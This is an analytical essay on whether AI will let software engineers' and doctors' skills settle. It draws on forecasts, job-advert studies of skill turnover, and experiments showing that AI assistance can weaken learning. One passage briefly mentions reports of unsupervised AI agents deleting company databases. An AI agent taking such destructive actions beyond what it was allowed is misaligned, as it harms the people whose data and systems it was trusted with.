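- AI does 90 percent of engineers' tasks, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

Amodei says AI already writes 90 percent of the code at Anthropic and some of its customers. He also thinks demand will fall, but gives no date.

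Amodei's argument depends on progress on checkable tasks carrying over to other work. He says that developers already see this happening, but he has a little doubt about tasks such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Software engineering includes both kinds of task. A test can show that a program runs, but not that it does what the client needed. The results from late 2026 support the prediction much better for the checkable part than for the rest.

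The centaur phase would also be brief only if people ran out of useful things to do. Amodei's own account is less drastic than the chess comparison. He says that even when AI does all of today's tasks, engineers will be able to move to "new higher-level things" and manage. Chess players had no such option, because choosing moves is all the game involves. If engineers do move up, the partnership would continue with a different mix of skills. Demand for engineers would fall by 90 percent only if customers also bought too little extra software to offset the need for fewer engineers on each project.

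Amodei expects AI to spread through the economy faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. A large company has to get legal, security and compliance approval, so it adopts a coding agent months later than a start-up. He sees what AI can do earlier than most people, but he runs a company that sells coding agents and profits when customers believe the agents will soon be able to do the whole job.

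### The case for a lasting human role

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect software work to keep requiring people. They describe it as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, write it, and then test it, maintain it and answer for it. AI has mostly compressed the writing step. Deciding and delivering require a deep understanding of the software and the business, which takes people time to build.

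They cite studies in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. A standard formula shows how much this limits the gain. If a fraction s of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, then:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Developers could work only about 1.1 times as fast if s is 9 percent, but nearly 2.6 times as fast if it is 61 percent. This range is too wide for the figures alone to show whether coding was the main constraint, and AI may also speed up testing and debugging.

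Narayanan and Kapoor also point to layoff notices in New York State, which requires companies to say whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. They found that only 46 of about 25,000 affected workers came from a company that said it did. Companies may be under-reporting, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI tends to reduce hiring more than it causes dismissals. They cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

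Their main claim is that better AI will not remove the outer layers. Once a company can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage. The valuable human decisions then move to a higher level. They see no limit to this process because software keeps becoming more complex. They also argue that societies can use norms and law to keep people accountable, even if people are no longer technically necessary. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

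Part of their argument depends more on AI's present weaknesses than they suggest. They say that no sensible team would ship critical software without fully testing and understanding it, because today's AI is so unreliable. If AI became reliable, keeping people involved would depend more on accountability, which may not be strong enough in software, a field they describe as lightly regulated. They treat stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases as rare exceptions, but also say nobody has good data on whether such careless use is increasing.

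The deciding layer is harder to test. The Remote Labor Index can't test it because every project begins with a client's written brief, so a person has already done much of the deciding. AI models' failures at designing evaluations and planning experiments support Narayanan and Kapoor's view for now, though companies keep replacing the models that were tested.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument better supports the view that humans will keep a role than that the mix of skills will settle. People whose decisions keep moving to a higher level have to keep learning to make new kinds of decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect "massive structural shifts" in how software gets made, and are unsure whether today's engineers will fill the new roles. They disagree sharply with Amodei about jobs but much less about skills. A programmer who believed either side would not expect to be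 working the same way in ten years, except in the broad sense of still using some combination of software skills, AI skills and domain expertise.

### What expert forecasts add

Large surveys of experts show a similar split between tasks and jobs. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right. Respondents may have thought of responsibility and human contact when asked about occupations, or they may just have reacted to the wording.

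Surveys also go out of date quickly. In an earlier one, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers surveyed in 2016 gave median dates of 2053 for AI to do a surgeon's job and 2026 for it to write high school essays. ChatGPT could write such essays reasonably well in 2022. Surgery also requires physical skill, so the error about essays doesn't mean the date for surgeons is too late.

Individual forecasters have recently underestimated progress too. In January 2026, the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours, and Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too low. METR's estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier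 AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its older set of tasks.

After METR's report on Anthropic, forecasts for AI research became more aggressive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its staff still set priorities and judge results.

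These dates are for companies that build the tools, have enormous computing budgets and can change how they work quickly. They are a reasonable guide to how early automation could arrive somewhere, but not much help in predicting when it would reach a hospital or an ordinary software team.

### Slow adoption and sudden jumps

Workers' skills depend on the tool they have, not the best one available. Suppose that hospital staff need three months to learn how far to trust each new version of an AI system. If a new version arrives every four months, they are fully skilled for only one month in four. If the hospital approves one version and keeps it for two years, they are fully skilled for 21 of those months, and their teachers have time to find out which of its mistakes matter. Working practices can therefore settle in one workplace while AI keeps improving elsewhere.

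The disadvantage is that the hospital's staff would face one very large change instead of several small ones. If the length of task that AI could handle doubled every six months, the hospital's next version would handle tasks 16 times as long. The hospital would also find it harder to defend keeping the old version as the gap grew, especially if the new one would have caught something that harmed a patient.

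Even steady improvement can take work away from people in sudden steps. When a model meets 65 percent of the requirements, someone still has to find and fix the faults. Once it meets nearly all of them, Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over the whole task. Epoch AI now partly automates one simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the test when Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt. Until shortly before then, a person making those charts with AI could easily have thought that the division of work had settled.

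New kinds of model can also change what users need to know. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Performance made a one-off jump when they arrived, then improved two to three times as fast as before. Many people had learned to tell earlier models to think step by step, which reasoning models made mostly unnecessary.

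A settled practice can become harmful without anyone noticing. As in the earlier example of the human checker, a rule that doctors must check every AI reading could start to reduce accuracy once the AI became good enough. To find out, a hospital would have to keep checking both the AI's readings and the doctors' final decisions against what later turned out to be wrong with the patients.

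## What job adverts show about the speed of skill change

If AI tools keep changing what workers need to know, employers should keep changing the skills they ask for in job adverts. Economists therefore measure skill turnover by comparing adverts from different years. An advert lists the skills an employer hopes to find, which can differ a lot from the skills people use in the job. But there are huge numbers of adverts, and they go back to well before the current AI tools.

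### How adverts become a measure of turnover

*Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) used 22.7 million US job adverts from 2007 and 2019. Burning Glass Technologies (now Lightcast) collected the adverts from job boards and employers' websites. Its software converts the wording of each advert into a list of standard skills, from "problem-solving" to JavaScript. The average advert lists nine skills.

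For each occupation, Deming and Noray calculated the share of adverts that listed each skill in each year. They then added up the changes, ignoring whether each one was a rise or a fall:

skill change = Σ |share of adverts listing the skill in 2019 − share in 2007|

The consulting firm PwC uses the same formula, and its *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) gives a two-skill example. Out of 100 adverts in each year, the number listing skill A rises from 50 to 65, and the number listing skill B falls from 30 to 25. The shares of adverts listing each skill change by 0.15 and 0.05, so the total is 0.20.

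The average score for 2007 to 2019 was about 3. If every advert listed nine skills in both years, a score of 3 would mean that employers had replaced one and a half of them, which is a fairly modest change for twelve years.

The formula gives equal weight to a skill that takes an afternoon to learn and one that takes five years. It also compares only two dates, so it misses any skill that appears and disappears in between. Employers don't list skills they take for granted, so a hospital advertising for a surgeon is unlikely to ask for knowledge of anatomy.

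### Programming and medicine from 2007 to 2019

Deming and Noray also counted adverts that listed new skills. They called a skill new if at least 1,000 adverts listed it in 2019 and it was either absent in 2007 or at most a twentieth as common then. They compared adverts by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, so that changes in who was advertising would not distort the result.

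By 2019, 47 percent of adverts for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with 29 percent of all adverts. In education, law and social services the figure was below 20 percent. Old skills also disappeared fastest in computing, where 16 percent of the 2007 adverts listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash.

Specific software accounted for about a third of the change in skills across all occupations, so much of the turnover in programming was one tool replacing another, as when Flash disappeared. Programmers had to keep learning new tools throughout their careers. In computing and engineering, about 41 percent of adverts listed a new skill, for both beginners and people with 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29 percent for beginners to 24 percent for those with four or more years' experience.

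Healthcare and education jobs changed the least among professional jobs. The new skills that mattered most in healthcare had more to do with paperwork than treatment. They were electronic medical records and ICD-10, a set of diagnosis codes that US medical billing adopted in 2015.

However, licensing may hide change in medicine. An advert can ask for a licence or specialist certificate instead of listing skills, so the skills can change while the advert stays the same. If medical schools start to teach a new technique, for example, hospitals know that recent graduates have learned it and don't need to mention it. Deming and Noray acknowledge that their measure may understate change in licensed jobs. Low turnover in the skills listed in doctors' adverts is therefore weak evidence that medical skills are settled, and changes in curricula and treatment are more informative.

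### What turnover does to the value of experience

Deming and Noray built a model in which workers learn on the job while some of what they know goes out of date. A worker's earnings in year t of a career are proportional to:

[H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

H is what the worker learned in school, a is how much they learn each year, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The first part of the formula grows with experience, and the second part reduces it.

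A worker who starts with H = 10 and learns a = 1 a year raises the first part from 10 to 20 over ten years. If 2 percent of tasks change each year, the worker then earns about 16.3, or 63 percent more than at the start. If 8 percent change, the worker earns about 8.7, and a new graduate earning 10 is worth more to the employer. With these numbers, someone with ten years' experience earns less than a new graduate once more than about 6.7 percent of tasks change each year. Earnings keep rising for about 40 years when 2 percent of tasks change each year, but peak after two years when 8 percent do.

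In this model, a settled profession would have a Δ that stayed low, though not necessarily at zero. Experienced people would earn clearly more than new graduates for most of their careers, and few would leave for slower-changing work. A steady Δ would not be enough on its own, because at a constant 8 percent everyone would have to keep relearning the job.

Real careers fit the model reasonably well. US graduates in computer science and engineering earn about 45 percent more than graduates in other subjects early in their careers, but only 33 percent more by age 50. The share working in computing and engineering falls from 59 percent at age 26 to 41 percent at 50, and nearly all of this decline comes from people moving into management outside those fields. Their earnings still rise a lot with age, so obsolescence has not usually outweighed learning. Deming and Noray accept that differences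 in promotion and training opportunities also contribute to these patterns.

The model would be hard to use to test AI's effect on skills, because it assumes that all of a worker's knowledge ages at the same rate and that demand for the occupation stays fixed. If AI took over the work of junior programmers and their pay fell, the gap between junior and senior pay would widen, as it would in a settled profession, even if the seniors were relearning their jobs every year. This is a realistic worry because payroll data already show fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI.

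### Skills borrowed from other occupations

A skill that is new to one occupation may already be used in another. For example, a kind of data analysis that only accountants' adverts listed in 2010 might appear in adverts for machine operators in 2024. *Occupational Skill Mixing Under Breakthrough GPTs* (Li, 2026) studied how often US employers borrow skills from other occupations in this way. ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology, not the model behind ChatGPT.)

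On average, 47.6 percent of the skills listed for an occupation in 2024 had not appeared in that occupation's adverts in 2010. Li writes in the introduction that almost all of these new skills were borrowed, but later gives the borrowed share as 45.4 percent of them. It seems most likely that 45.4 percent is a share of all the occupation's skills, which would mean that about 95 percent of the new ones were borrowed, consistent with the introduction.

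If the new skills are borrowed from other occupations, that slightly supports the forecast that skills will settle. Schools can teach a borrowed skill by copying an existing course, but they would first have to work out how to teach a completely new one.

Most workers would have experienced less change than the 47.6 percent figure suggests, because it counts every skill that appears in an occupation's adverts, including rare ones, and an occupation can have thousands. Li also found that 28 to 38 percent of adverts in high-skill occupations required at least one borrowed skill, compared with 48 to 62 percent in farming, craft, machine-operating and elementary jobs. Most of the borrowed skills involved computing or analysis, and many came from professionals' jobs.

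To test whether technology caused the borrowing, Li identified patents that were unusually original and cited across many fields. Li then matched them to the technologies that each occupation uses and compared local job markets before and after their first exposure. Exposure raised the number of borrowed skills by roughly 4 to 6 percent, and the increase was still there eight years later. Over six years, the effects add up to 14 percent for low-skill occupations and 5 percent for high-skill ones. An earlier version, *Optimal Skill Mixing Under Technological Advancements* (Li 2023), relied more on surveys of workers and also found relatively little mixing in highly paid managerial and professional jobs.

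The effect appeared quickly and then stayed about the same size. That suggests each major technology changes the mix of skills once, and the new mix then lasts until the next one arrives. But Li's examples of these patents, which include warehouse robots and delivery drones, date from before 2017, so the results may not carry over to large language models. Li's examples of original but narrowly useful patents are mostly surgical staplers and spinal implants. New surgical equipment may change what surgeons need to know without affecting anyone else, and that kind of change would barely show up in a study of borrowing.

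*Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) seems to contradict Li. It uses O*NET, a US database built largely from surveys of workers, to study what jobs required between 2011 and 2025. Within each occupation, jobs came to require more proficiency in the abilities and knowledge most exposed to AI. But occupations more exposed overall came to require a narrower range of them.

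Both results could be right. Li counted items in adverts, and an employer can add three software packages to an advert without needing a more versatile person. Cantarella and colleagues scored jobs on a fixed list of broad abilities, skills and areas of knowledge, so they would detect a loss of versatility but not a new software requirement. Their finding is only a correlation, and their data on the performance of AI models begin in 2023. If the finding holds up, people in AI-exposed jobs will need deeper knowledge of fewer subjects, which would suit someone whose main task is to judge a machine's output.

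### Adverts that ask for AI skills

Employers wanted AI skills well before ChatGPT. Deming and Noray found that the share of science, technology and engineering adverts that listed machine learning or AI rose from 3.9 percent in 2007 to 20.4 percent in 2019. US adverts requiring AI skills passed one million in 2025, up 66 percent in a year, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Is Reshaping U.S. Jobs and Skills, Creating a Two-Track Labor Market*. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) reports that jobs requiring AI skills grew 69 percent worldwide, compared with 9 percent for all jobs.

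PwC's category of AI skills covers both machine learning and prompt engineering (writing good instructions for an AI model), as APAC Outlook's *A New Divide* notes. It would therefore include adverts from a company hiring engineers to build a model and from a clinic that wants someone who can use a chatbot. Part of the growth is the AI industry hiring more people, so it doesn't show how many ordinary programmers or doctors now need AI skills.

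Prompt engineering briefly looked like an occupation of its own. In early 2023 Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at up to $335,000 a year. Two years later, "The Hottest AI Job of 2023 Is Already Obsolete", an article in the Wall Street Journal, reported that searches for the job on the website Indeed had risen from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then dropped to between 20 and 30. In a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers, prompt engineer came second from last among the new roles their companies were considering. Models had become better at inferring what people meant, and companies were teaching ordinary staff to write prompts.

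The job title "prompt engineer" clearly faded fast, although searches measure the interest of job seekers, not employers, and the skill lasted longer than the title. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that mentions of prompt engineering rose sharply after 2021 in a collection of 157,552 adverts. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the collection combines a dozen public datasets from different websites and years, and several of them contained only AI or data jobs. But it fits the idea that prompting went from being a job to being one skill listed in adverts for other jobs.

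Employers may eventually stop mentioning skill with coding agents. Few adverts for office jobs now ask for the ability to send email, because everyone can do it. If nearly all programmers use coding agents, a fall in adverts that mention them could mean that the skill had become universal or useless, and it would be impossible to tell which from the adverts alone.

Job adverts are less informative about clinicians. A hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans can train the radiologists it already employs, and has little reason to require new ones to have experience with that product. Secretarial and clerical work in medicine may change sooner. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) lists medical secretaries among the jobs in which AI takes over a large share of the expert tasks.

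### Whether turnover has sped up since 2022

PwC's report provides the most direct evidence on recent skill change. It draws on more than a billion job adverts from 27 countries and territories, including 449 million from the US. PwC ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared skill change in the most and least exposed quarters.

| Period | Extra skill change in the most exposed jobs, compared with the least exposed |
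|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 25% |
| 2019 to 2024 | 66% |
| 2019 to 2025 | 116% |

All three periods start in 2019, so these are running totals, not yearly rates, but they still imply that turnover has sped up. Suppose the least exposed jobs scored 4 in 2023 and stayed at 4. The most exposed jobs would then have scored 5 in 2023, 6.6 in 2024 and 8.6 in 2025. That is an average rise of 1.25 a year up to 2023, followed by rises of 1.6 and 2. If the least exposed jobs also kept changing after 2023, turnover in the most exposed jobs sped up even more.

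This reasoning could fail if the least exposed jobs moved back towards their 2019 requirements after 2023. This is possible because they include jobs such as cooking, where the pandemic may have changed adverts temporarily. Longer adverts may also account for some of the increase. PwC found that the number of skills employers asked for grew by between a third and two thirds from 2018 to 2025, depending on the type of job, and recruiters can now use chatbots to write long lists in seconds. Deming and Noray adjusted their scores for changes in the number of skills per advert, but PwC does not mention such an adjustment when it explains its method.

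PwC also sells advice on AI and on reorganising workforces, and partners from those businesses helped to produce the report. PwC's own AI staff rated how well current systems can perform each human ability, and those ratings determined which jobs counted as exposed to AI. This doesn't make the results wrong, but PwC has an obvious interest in finding an "AI skills earthquake".

The World Economic Forum, whose members include many large companies, asks employers what they expect instead of studying adverts. In its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, more than 1,000 employers expected on average that 39 percent of workers' existing skills would be transformed or outdated by 2030. The equivalent figure in 2023 was 44 percent. The Forum suggests the figure may have fallen partly because more workers had received training.

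These answers are hard to take literally. Losing 39 percent of skills in five years means losing more than 9 percent a year. In Deming and Noray's model, with the same numbers as before, ten years of experience would then leave a worker worse off than having none. The employers were presumably counting skills that need some updating as well as those nobody will need. They were also guessing. The Forum promotes retraining programmes, which gives it a reason to emphasise the problem.

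PwC measured what employers asked for in job adverts, so its figures deserve more weight than a survey of expectations. The speed of skill change was most likely still rising in 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which probably include programming. The adverts give no good reason to think it has risen or fallen for doctors.

PwC predicts that AI will reduce the expertise that software developers need and increase the expertise that radiologists need. It calls the first kind of job "democratised" and the second "professionalised", using a method that draws on Autor and Thompson's work on expertise. Since 2018, employers' lists of skills have grown twice as fast for professionalised jobs as for democratised ones. Since 2021, pay has risen by 37 percent in professionalised jobs and 26 percent in democratised ones. But PwC's labels rest on estimates of which tasks AI can take over, and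 the averages cover hundreds of occupations, so they do not show that programming has already become easier or radiology harder.

PwC also argues that AI is making junior jobs more like senior ones. In the US, skills that employers used to ask of experienced staff, such as team building and managing people, make up 52 percent of the new requirements in the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI and 7 percent in the least exposed. Between 2019 and 2025, adverts for exposed junior jobs that had started to require such skills grew by 35 percent, while adverts for other exposed junior jobs fell by 10 percent.

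The comparison of growth rates is less convincing than it looks. PwC counts a skill as new to an occupation if no more than 5 entry-level adverts mentioned it in 2019 and more than 10 did in 2025. An occupation that posts more adverts will pass that threshold more easily, even if the typical advert has not changed. Growth may therefore have caused some jobs to count as more senior, rather than the reverse.

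### How earlier waves of change ended

The spread of the personal computer is the best precedent in the advert data for skill turnover rising and then falling. Deming and Noray studied it using adverts from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Boston Globe. In science, technology and engineering jobs, the rate of skill change more than doubled between the mid-1970s and about 1980, rose again in the mid-1980s and fell in the 1990s. In other jobs, it stayed roughly constant.

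Pay followed the same pattern. In the mid-1970s, young people in these technical jobs earned almost no more than their age and occupation would predict. Their advantage rose to 24 percent in the mid-1980s and fell to 8 percent by the late 1990s. This makes sense if recent graduates are most valuable when older workers' skills are going out of date. Computers were still improving very quickly in the 1990s, so this case resembles compilers, where skills settled while the tool kept getting better. However, the stability did not last, and between 2007 and 2019 turnover in technical jobs was again high relative to other jobs.

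Whole occupations also grow and shrink. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured this "churn" back to 1880 by adding up how much each occupation's share of employment changed over a decade. For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of US employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to the total. Churn was highest from 1940 to 1970, when people were leaving farms and railways, and lowest from 1990 to 2017, even though many people at the time worried about automation.

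Churn between 2010 and 2022 was the highest since the 1970s. But churn between 2010 and 2019 was among the lowest on record, so the increase came almost entirely from the pandemic years and their aftermath. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, too late to have caused the increase. Deming and colleagues suggest that earlier kinds of AI may have contributed, for instance by helping online shops take business from physical ones, but they leave open whether the higher churn will last.

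Churn, like total employment, is weak evidence about skills, but the long record gives some idea of how slowly major technologies change the economy. Farming's share of US employment fell by about 4 percentage points a decade for 90 years. Deming and colleagues expect the effects of AI to take decades too. If so, a mix of skills that forms in the next few years may be an early stage of a much longer change.

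Pay for new kinds of work is another way to judge whether skills have settled, because the premium for scarce expertise should shrink as more people acquire it. Autor and colleagues tested this in an MIT Stone Center paper, using the job titles that Americans gave in surveys between 2011 and 2023. They compared people with similar backgrounds in the same detailed occupation, industry and county. People whose job titles first appeared between 2000 and 2018 earned about 5 percent more than people with titles from before 1970. The premium was 1.6 percent for titles from 1980 to 2000 and slightly negative for titles from the 1970s.

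The pay premium for new jobs seems to fade as the jobs age, but Autor and colleagues could not completely rule out that the newest jobs are just better ones that would have paid more at any age. Fading is the more likely explanation because they found the same decline among jobs linked to new technology and among others, such as conference planners. The technology-linked jobs started with a much larger premium, about 9 percent, and still had about 3.5 percent after about 20 years, according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026).

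NBER also describes a study by Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo, who traced 6,259 technologies through patents and 300 million job adverts. About 57 percent of the jobs associated with a brand-new technology require a degree, compared with 34 percent for a technology that is 80 years old. Bartel and Lichtenberg's theory predicts this decline, although it averages only about 3 percentage points a decade. A typical technology affects the most jobs 35 years after it appears. Like Autor and colleagues, the researchers mostly compared old and new technologies at the same time, so some of the difference may be because recent inventions are more complicated.

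The pay premium for AI skills has not started to fade. PwC's estimate of the average premium rose from 57 percent to 62 percent in the latest year. These figures are far larger than Autor's, and they may partly reflect employers asking for AI skills mainly when they want senior or specialised people, so learning to use a coding agent is unlikely to raise a programmer's pay by 62 percent. But the rise suggests that the supply of AI skills is not yet catching up with demand.

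## Experiments on people working with AI

Job adverts show what employers want people to know, but not whether people still learn it when AI does part of the work, or whether those who have learned it add anything to what the AI can do alone. The forecast of a lasting mix of human knowledge and AI use depends on the answers to both questions. Experiments suit these questions because researchers can give AI to a random half of a group and compare the two halves.

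### Learning a new programming library

In research for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well 52 programmers learned Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had tried Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write correct solutions to both tasks if asked.

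Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for those who had coded by hand, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

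The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. If they are right, the assistant removed the practice people most need to check an assistant's work.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted nearly all of its members by how they had used the assistant.

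| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
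| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The evidence that asking for explanations solves the problem is weak, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and people who like to understand their code might have scored well anyway. The best result also comes from only two people. The gap between 50 and 67 percent is much firmer evidence, because access to the assistant was assigned at random.

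Shen and Tamkin cut the experiment from five tasks to two, partly so that people with AI would not meet more concepts just by finishing more tasks. This probably makes AI look worse than it would at work, where people who finish sooner go on to meet more concepts. Taking the quiz scores at face value, a programmer with AI would need to cover about a third more material in the same time to learn as much as one without it. A saving of two minutes is far too small to allow that, but a much faster tool might. Anthropic nevertheless expects coding agents to harm learning more than this chat assistant did, even though it sells them.

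The quiz also can't show that programmers will need to know Trio. If AI becomes as reliable as compilers, programmers may need to know Trio no more than most of them now need to know assembly language.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding programmers who would work without AI. In two early pilots, 25 to 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, so the researchers had to move to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

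### What happens when the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a series of problems, and the rest had no AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups tried the same three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

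| Experiment | People in the analysis | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI who were bad at fractions could pass by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the repeat, everyone first took a short screening test without AI. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people perform worse straight after losing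 AI. The evidence that they give up more easily is mixed, though the reading experiment supports that conclusion.

In the repeated fractions experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89 percent, well above the group without AI, although both had apparently worked without it. Those who chose not to use the assistant were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though their scores on the short test beforehand were not significantly different. Self-selection could also explain part of the advantage of asking for hints over asking for answers.

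These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and participants faced the final problems immediately after losing access to the assistant. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect would last until the next day. A doctor with a sick patient also has far more reason to keep trying than a volunteer who earns $3.40 whether or not they give up.

### Tutors, explanations and experience

The harm can be avoided. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave students in high school maths classes two forms of GPT-4. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was a tutor instructed to protect learning by giving hints. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that nearly a thousand students took part and that the sessions covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in three grades.

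The plain chatbot raised students' marks in practice sessions by 48 percent, and the tutor raised them by 127 percent. In later exams without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot did 17 percent worse than students who had never had AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students without AI, so their gains in practice did not carry over to the exams.

Some people learn more with AI than without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial in which Contractor and Reyes gave an AI assistant to some of 211 participants. Access raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains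 once they no longer had it. In another trial of 117 people, Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes the longest randomised trial of professionals in this group, which lasted three months. Autor and colleagues gave AI to practising patent lawyers and later set them a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it were no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. This pattern is worrying for a profession because some juniors could fall behind without it showing in the average.

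The call-centre study that found large gains for novices also found that, when the AI assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This suggests that they had learned something from its suggestions. But those agents read and chose between suggestions all day, whereas a programmer who hands a whole task to a coding agent may see much less of the reasoning.

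Yao's own evidence covers years instead of months, though it does not come from an experiment. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody recorded whether they used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT came out, ordinary users with stronger signs of AI use improved their contest ratings slightly less, by about 6 percent of the average gain. There was no clear association among users who also competed in elite contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, select people who use AI to help them practise instead of having it solve the problems for them. This is plausible, but people who chose easier problems might show similar signs without using AI.

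### The missing experiment on medical training

Trials with trainee doctors and medical students mostly don't measure how well they work without AI. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found that students reasoned better about cases when they had AI available. Given the results with patent lawyers and schoolchildren, we can't assume that these students would also do better alone.

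Trainees may also lose chances to practise for reasons unrelated to how they use a chatbot. Yao points to Beane's research on robotic surgery, where the expert at the console controlled the whole operation and needed less help from trainees. Some trainees had to find unofficial ways to learn. An experiment that gives each student a laptop and a list of cases can't detect this problem, because no senior doctor is present to take over the work.

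To test for never-skilling directly, researchers could randomly assign training programmes to different rules on AI, follow their trainees for several years and regularly test them without AI. Some trainees would presumably become good at switching between aided and unaided work, so their early losses might fade, but others might never catch up. The experiments so far can't show which is more common over a career, or how quickly an experienced doctor could relearn a lost skill. The Polish colonoscopy study is closer to everyday medicine than these experiments are, but had no randomised comparison group.

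These trials show that learning depends a lot on how people use the tool and what their teachers test. Training norms are therefore important, and one employer could preserve skills while another using the same model lets them decay.

### Doctors, AI, and doctors with AI

Even a well-trained doctor might not improve on AI working alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an early trial, published in 2024, in which fifty doctors, nearly half of them still in training, worked through written cases. Access to GPT-4 barely helped them. Doctors who had it along with the usual reference materials scored a median of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with the reference materials alone. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

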